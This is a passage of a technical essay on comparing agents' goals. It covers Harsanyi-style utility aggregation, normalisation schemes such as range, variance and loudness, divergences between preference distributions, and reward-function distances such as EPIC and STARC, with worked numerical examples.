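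Maccheroni and his colleagues replace independence with an axiom called weak certainty independence. When we mix two acts with the same sure outcome, their ranking may depend on the proportion we use but not on which sure outcome we choose. For example, the agent values a lottery with a known 40% chance of winning at 0.40 and the bet on red at 0.38, so it prefers the lottery. If we mix each of them half and half with a certain loss, the lottery is worth 0.20 and the bet 0.22. The ranking reverses because the agent worries less about having the wrong probabilities when less is at stake. If we mix them with a certain win instead, the values are 0.70 and 0.72, so the bet is still better.

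In 2011, Tomasz Strzalecki showed that Savage's sure-thing principle is the main axiom that must be added to those for variational preferences to get multiplier preferences. An agent can satisfy this principle and still violate independence. Castagnoli and colleagues explain that the two conditions are less similar than they look, because the sure-thing principle concerns the outcomes of acts in each state, while independence concerns mixtures of probabilities.

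Neither theory explains the Allais choices if the agent knows the probabilities, because both then reduce to expected utility. But θ affects choices when the probabilities are uncertain, unlike the α of an expected-utility maximiser. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an agent with θ = 1 finds the bet on red as good as a known 38% chance of winning, and an agent with θ = 0.25 finds it as good as a known 17% chance. We can therefore tell from their choices which agent trusts its best guess more, but not which wants to win more.

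## Measuring how far apart two agents' goals are

For an agent that satisfies the four axioms, none of the six representations removes both the zero and the unit of utility without replacing them with a convention.

| Representation | Zero of utility | Unit of utility | What else matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random target | Fixed at the worst outcome | Fixed by the gap between worst and best | Which outcomes are on the list |
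| Ratio of two measures | We have to choose it | Cancels | The agent's beliefs |
| Exponential rule | Cancels | We have to choose it, through α | How we divide up the outcomes |
| Matching agent | Cancels | Fixed by how much the agent gives up for entropy | How we divide up the outcomes |
| Log probability as utility | Cancels | Fixed by definition, at α = 1 | The weights, if agents form a pool |
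| Choice frequencies | Cancel it | Fixed by the noise in the choices | The menu and the wording |

Only the matching agent's choices reveal its distribution, and they do so by violating the independence axiom. Comparing two agents of any other kind requires a common utility scale, or a measure whose result doesn't depend on the scale. People who want to add up different agents' utilities have studied the choice of scale most closely.

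### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Suppose a group and all its members satisfy the four axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. In 1955, Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then have the form

W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) + a constant.

This follows from linear algebra. The difference in expected utility between two lotteries is a linear function of the differences between their probabilities. The group's function must be zero whenever every member's function is zero, and any linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the members' functions. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, we can choose weights that are all positive.

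The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Agent 1 prefers A to B by 0.5, and agent 3 prefers B to A by 0.1. A group of these two agents chooses A if their weights are equal, and B if agent 3's weight is more than five times agent 1's. Both weightings satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Requiring equal weights doesn't settle the choice, because the utilities (9, 10, 0) describe agent 3's preferences as well as (0.9, 1, 0) do, and with (9, 10, 0) equal weights lead to B.

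Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, apart from ties, any bargaining outcome that we can't improve for one agent without harming another maximises some sum of the agents' rescaled utilities. Standard bargaining solutions, such as Nash's, therefore amount to different ways of setting the scales.

### Loudness

The same problem arises with a single agent if we don't know what it wants. The friend booking a trip thinks it 70% likely that the traveller's favourite city is Cardiff and 30% likely that it is Amsterdam. She might choose the city with the highest expected utility across the two possibilities. If the utility function for each possibility runs from 0 to 1, Cardiff scores 0.7 and Amsterdam 0.3. But if the function for the Amsterdam-lover runs from 0 to 5, Amsterdam scores 1.5 and she would choose it instead, even though her beliefs and the preferences she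 is considering haven't changed.

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, analyse this problem in a note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had in mind an AI system that is uncertain about what people would want it to do. Let P(m) be the probability of possibility m, and let s(m) be the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the utility function we have chosen for it. They show that only the product matters for decisions:

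L(m) = P(m)·s(m) / Σ P(k)·s(k).

L(m) is called the loudness of m. In the friend's second calculation, the loudness of Cardiff-loving is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32, and that of Amsterdam-loving is 0.68. Maximising expected utility gives the same choices whether we use the original probabilities and scales, or rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and use the loudnesses as the probabilities. A prior over preferences therefore isn't enough to determine those choices until we have chosen a utility function to represent each preference.

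Evidence still changes the loudnesses in the usual way. If the traveller says something that a Cardiff-lover is twice as likely to say, the ratio of the loudnesses doubles in Cardiff's favour. The friend could also phone her and ask which she prefers, an option that a group with conflicting interests doesn't have.

Fallenstein and Stiennon think people have intuitions about how likely a hypothesis is, but much less clear ones about how strong the preferences under it are. When we learn another agent's preferences from its behaviour, nothing could make them twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. They conclude that we might as well choose the loudnesses directly. This makes the choice explicit but gives no guidance on which loudnesses to choose.

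### Range, sum and variance

Range normalisation gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, as the running example does. Sum normalisation gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and makes the utilities add up to 1. If an agent thinks all outcomes are equally likely, its sum-normalised utilities are the same as the ratio form's Q with the zero at the worst outcome. Variance normalisation gives every agent's utilities the same variance across outcomes.

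The choice of scale can change what a group does. Suppose agents 2 and 3 must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of C. The table gives the sum of their expected utilities on each scale, with the worst outcome set to 0.

| Scale | B for certain | Lottery | Group's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | B |
| Sum of 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Lottery |
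| Variance of 1 | 2.22 | 2.30 | Lottery |

Agent 2 could also get the result it prefers on the range scale by lying. If it claims that C has a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the lottery's score rises to 1.03. Armstrong notes that every rule of this kind is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one agent a dictator.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that range normalisation is the only way to compare strengths of preference between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, disagree. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but their methods also apply to agents. They want a scale that gives each theory or agent an "equal say", and they compare scales by trying them on utilities with different shapes. The next table does this for four agents and ten outcomes,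 showing how far apart each agent's best and worst outcomes are on each scale.

| Agent's utilities before scaling | Range of 1 | Sum of 1 | Variance of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five outcomes at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| One at 1, eight at 0.5, one at 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| One at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The agents in the last two rows are symmetric, since one has a single outcome to avoid and the other has a single outcome to hope for. Sum normalisation gives the second agent nine times as much influence, which is hard to justify.

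Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalisation with the example of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% sure of a theory that sorts actions into the permissible and the forbidden, and forbids all lies. On the range scale, telling a lie is as bad under the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the first. So Sophie should not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation makes this result less likely because it scales down theories with high variance, such as one that divides everything into two distant groups.

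Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two general arguments for variance. In the first, a theory's influence is its distance from complete indifference. If we plot a utility function as a point, with one coordinate for each outcome, its ordinary distance from the nearest function that gives every outcome the same utility is proportional to its standard deviation, so giving every theory the same distance means giving them all the same variance. Other definitions of distance support other scales. For example, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalisation.

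The second argument is about voting power. Suppose we know nothing about the other weights, and we give an agent slightly more weight. The chance that this switches the group's choice from y to x is proportional to the gap between the agent's utilities for x and y, and so is the agent's benefit from the switch. The agent's expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. Averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of outcomes gives twice the variance, so agents get equal expected benefits only if their utilities have equal variances.

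This is the better argument, because it explains where the square comes from. But both arguments need a measure over outcomes. In the table, variance normalisation gives the agent in the second row 2.2 times the range of the agent in the first. With 20,000 outcomes, all but two of which the second agent places in the middle, the ratio would be 100. So how we count outcomes affects the result, as it did for the exponential rule. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, since listing an outcome twice leaves the best and worst unchanged. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* uses this insensitivity to duplicates, called cloning indifference, as one of the conditions for judging scales.

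Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would count outcomes using the decision-maker's prior probabilities and apply the scale across all the decisions she might face. Applying it separately to each decision leads to cycles. Suppose an agent with weight 0.4 ranks three options z, y, x from best to worst, while two agents with weight 0.3 each rank them x, z, y and y, x, z. When only two options are available, every scale puts the same gap between them for each agent, so the option with more total weight behind it wins. The group then chooses y over x and z over y, each with a weight of 0.7, but x over z with a weight of 0.6.

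They conclude that variance normalisation is the best statistical method, but Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, thinks no method is clearly best. They also disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say has anything to do with how the theories really compare. For agents, a scale that is fair for voting may be a poor guide to how much each agent cares, because an agent that is nearly indifferent about everything gets the same variance as one with intense desires.

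### Distances between preference distributions

Once we choose a scale and a value of α, each agent has a preference distribution, but we still need a way to measure the distance between two of them. KL divergence depends on which agent comes first. For agents 1 and 3 with α = 8, it is 1.07 if we take the expectation over agent 1's distribution and 2.16 if we take it over agent 3's.

When α is large, the order of the distributions determines which agent's loss the divergence reflects. As α grows, agent 1's distribution concentrates on A, and the divergence divided by α approaches 0.1, the utility agent 3 loses if it gets A instead of B. With agent 3's distribution first, the ratio approaches 0.5, the utility agent 1 loses if it gets B instead of A. So if one agent will choose an outcome for both, the chooser's distribution should come first.

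Total variation distance is symmetric. If utilities run from 0 to 1, any agent's expected utilities for two lotteries differ by at most the total variation distance between them. However, the distance doesn't depend on how similar the outcomes are. If one traveller wants to go to Cardiff and another wants to go to Newport, a few miles away, their distributions are as far apart as they would be if the second wanted to go to Bangkok.

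Transport distance takes account of how similar the outcomes are. To calculate it, we move probability between outcomes until one distribution becomes the other. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance between the two outcomes, and the transport distance is the smallest possible total. If every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1, transport distance equals the total variation distance, as *TPO* (2026) notes for a finite set of groups.

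Suppose outcomes A and B are alike, at a distance of 0.2, and C is at a distance of 1 from both. With α = 1, turning agent 1's distribution into agent 2's means moving 0.121 of probability from B to C. Multiplying the probability moved by the distance gives 0.121. Turning agent 1's distribution into agent 3's means moving 0.108 from A to B and 0.024 from C to B, which gives a total of 0.046. By this measure, agent 3 is much closer to agent 1 than agent 2 is, whereas total variation puts agent 2 slightly closer.

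This is sensible if the outcomes have a natural arrangement, such as places on a map or sums of money. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) applies transport distance to an agent's actions and says it makes most sense when the actions are ordered. In general, we would have to decide how alike two outcomes are, and perhaps for whom. Two lottery tickets that differ by one digit look almost identical, but the owner of one may care a great deal which one wins. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a method that turns reward functions into distributions and compares them by transport distance, and warns that the conclusions depend strongly on these choices.

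### Distances that ignore affine changes

We can also compare two agents' utilities by their correlation, without turning them into distributions. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either agent's utilities. If we normalise both agents' utilities to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared difference between them is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation, so this difference depends only on the correlation.

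With three outcomes, this scaling places every agent that has a preference on a circle, and the correlation between two agents is the cosine of the angle between them. Agent 1 lies between the others, 60° from agent 2 and 35° from agent 3. If two agents choose between lotteries whose probabilities differ in a random direction, the chance that they disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. Agents 1 and 2 therefore disagree one time in three, and agents 1 and 3 about one time in five.

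In reinforcement learning, comparing goals is harder. An agent moves between states, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each move from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Two reward functions can look very different and still rank all policies the same way. For example, we can choose any function Φ of the state and add

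γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move. This is called potential shaping. Along any path, what we add on entering a state cancels what we subtract on leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. They criticized the usual test of a learned reward function, which is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In their example, a user and an agent have the same rankings as agents 1 and 2, and the agent seems to have learned the right goal until A is no longer available.

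EPIC has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. We replace R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, S′ and A are random states and a random action. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of s by 1. It also lowers the average that we subtract by 1, so the two effects cancel.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution.
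3. Turn this into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

If there is only one choice to make, shaping can only add a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the agents' utilities. When the coverage distribution weights A, B and C equally, agent 2's distance from agent 1 is 0.50 and agent 3's is 0.30. But with weights of 10% on C and 45% each on A and B, agent 2 is closer to agent 1, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.56 for agent 3. The order switches when C's weight is about 15%.

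Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss. If an agent follows the best policy for reward function R₂ instead of the best one for R₁, the loss in R₁ is at most

16K·‖R₁‖·EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is large if the policies often make moves that are rare under the coverage distribution. The guarantee is weak in practice. If K is 1 and every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) compared with another, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/8.

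*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticised EPIC for evaluating a learned reward function on moves that never occurred in its training, where its values may be meaningless. The paper proposes DARD, a measure that relies more on physically possible moves.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that use the rules of the environment. These distances also ignore a difference between reward functions that can't affect the ranking of policies. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the ranking is the same whether the reward is 5 in both cases or 10 in one and 0 in the other. EPIC can give a positive distance to two reward functions that differ only in this way.

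Computing a STARC distance also takes three steps. First, we replace each reward function with a standard version, for example by picking any fixed policy and working out how much better or worse each action is than following that policy. Second, we divide each standard version by a measure of its size, which removes the unit. Third, we measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on how much R₁ an agent can lose by switching to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, this loss is never more than a constant times the distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it ignores the environment. If the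 next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, so switching between them loses no reward.

Any two distances with both bounds differ by at most constant factors. In *STARC*, Skalse (2025) takes this to mean that the family captures similarity in an essentially unique way. That is true for deciding whether a distance is close to zero, but constant factors can change which of two agents is nearer to a third. For example, two methods that follow the STARC recipe give different answers about which agent is nearer to agent 1. The first subtracts each agent's mean utility, scales the result to length 1 and measures ordinary distance, which puts agent 2 at 1.00 from agent 1 and agent 3 at 0.60. The second subtracts the utility of A, divides by the largest absolute value that remains and takes the largest difference, which puts agent 2 at 0.50 and agent 3 at 0.61.

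In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is zero. Their estimates still ranked all the reward functions they tried in the expected order.

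### Later work on reward distances

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, propose SRRD, a distance for use when data on many moves is missing. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages include the remaining moves, whose rewards may be undefined. SRRD adds further averages to the adjustment so that it works with the moves in the sample. In their experiments, SRRD was better than EPIC at recognising reward functions that came from the same agent. They avoid STARC because evaluating a policy can take nearly as much computation as training one.

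For language models, a natural coverage distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gave to responses before training on a reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers tuning one base model on either of two rewards, and bounds how much the choice affects a third, true reward. Tuning multiplies the probability of each response by some factor. The difference in true reward between the two tuned models is at most the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of factors, both calculated with the base model's probabilities. Responses that the base model would almost never give therefore have little effect on this bound, unless tuning on one of the rewards makes them much more likely.

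Small differences between rewards can still have large effects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a reward function is correct except that it also gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. An agent that maximises its average reward then stays in that state. This doesn't contradict STARC's bounds, because their constants depend on the environment and may be large.

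A recent application suggests that distance from the right reward function is also a poor guide to practical success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises it based on the results. On ten robot-arm tasks, the generated reward functions had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. But revision didn't reduce the distance, and the correlation between distance and the ranking of scores was only −0.08. These tasks were scored by the share of attempts that succeeded, and many different rewards can teach a robot to open a drawer. EPIC's guarantee also applies only to the best policy for each reward, which training may not find.

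### Which agent is nearer to agent 1

The answer to the question about the three agents depends on the measure. Two agents are closer when their correlation is higher or when any of the other measures is lower. The divergences use outcomes drawn from agent 1's distribution.

| Measure | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Nearer to agent 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.82 | Agent 3 |
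| Correlation, C weighted 10% | 0.73 | 0.56 | Agent 2 |
| KL divergence, α = 1 | 0.060 | 0.038 | Agent 3 |
| KL divergence, α = 8 | 0.071 | 1.07 | Agent 2 |
| Total variation, α = 1 | 0.121 | 0.133 | Agent 2 |
| Transport, α = 1, A and B alike | 0.121 | 0.046 | Agent 3 |

Correlation with equal weights and KL divergence at α = 1 agree because, when α is small, the divergence between two agents is approximately α²/2 times the variance of the difference between their utilities, with every outcome counting equally. If both agents' utilities have a variance of 1, this is α²(1 − ρ), which orders agents as correlation does. At α = 8, the divergence mostly measures how much less the other agent likes A than its own favourite. Agent 2 likes no outcome more than A, so for agent 2 this difference is zero.

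Which of these measures we should use depends on what the agents will be able to do. If agent 1 has to let one of the others choose for it, we can measure its loss in its own utilities, as a share of the gap between its best and worst outcomes. This doesn't require comparing its utilities with any other agent's.

| Agent 1's loss | If agent 2 chooses | If agent 3 chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three outcomes available | 0 | 0.5 |
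| Only B and C available | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worst choice between two lotteries | 0.75 | 0.55 |

If the chooser can bring about whatever it likes best, agent 1 should pick agent 2, as KL divergence with a large α suggests. This remains true if A is unavailable less than half the time. The measure suits an agent with a lot of control over what happens, because such an agent will mostly get its favourite outcome, and its views about the others will hardly matter.

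The last row covers a chooser that might face any pair of lotteries. Agent 2 finds C as good as an even chance of A or B, so it might accept C instead, which would lower agent 1's expected utility by 0.75. Agent 3's worst choice is to accept a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C instead of A, which lowers agent 1's expected utility by 0.55. Agent 3 is therefore the safer chooser, and it is also closer to agent 1 by correlation with equal weights and by the usual STARC distances. These measures are more suitable when the chooser has little control, or when we are checking a learned goal that may have to guide choices nobody has foreseen.
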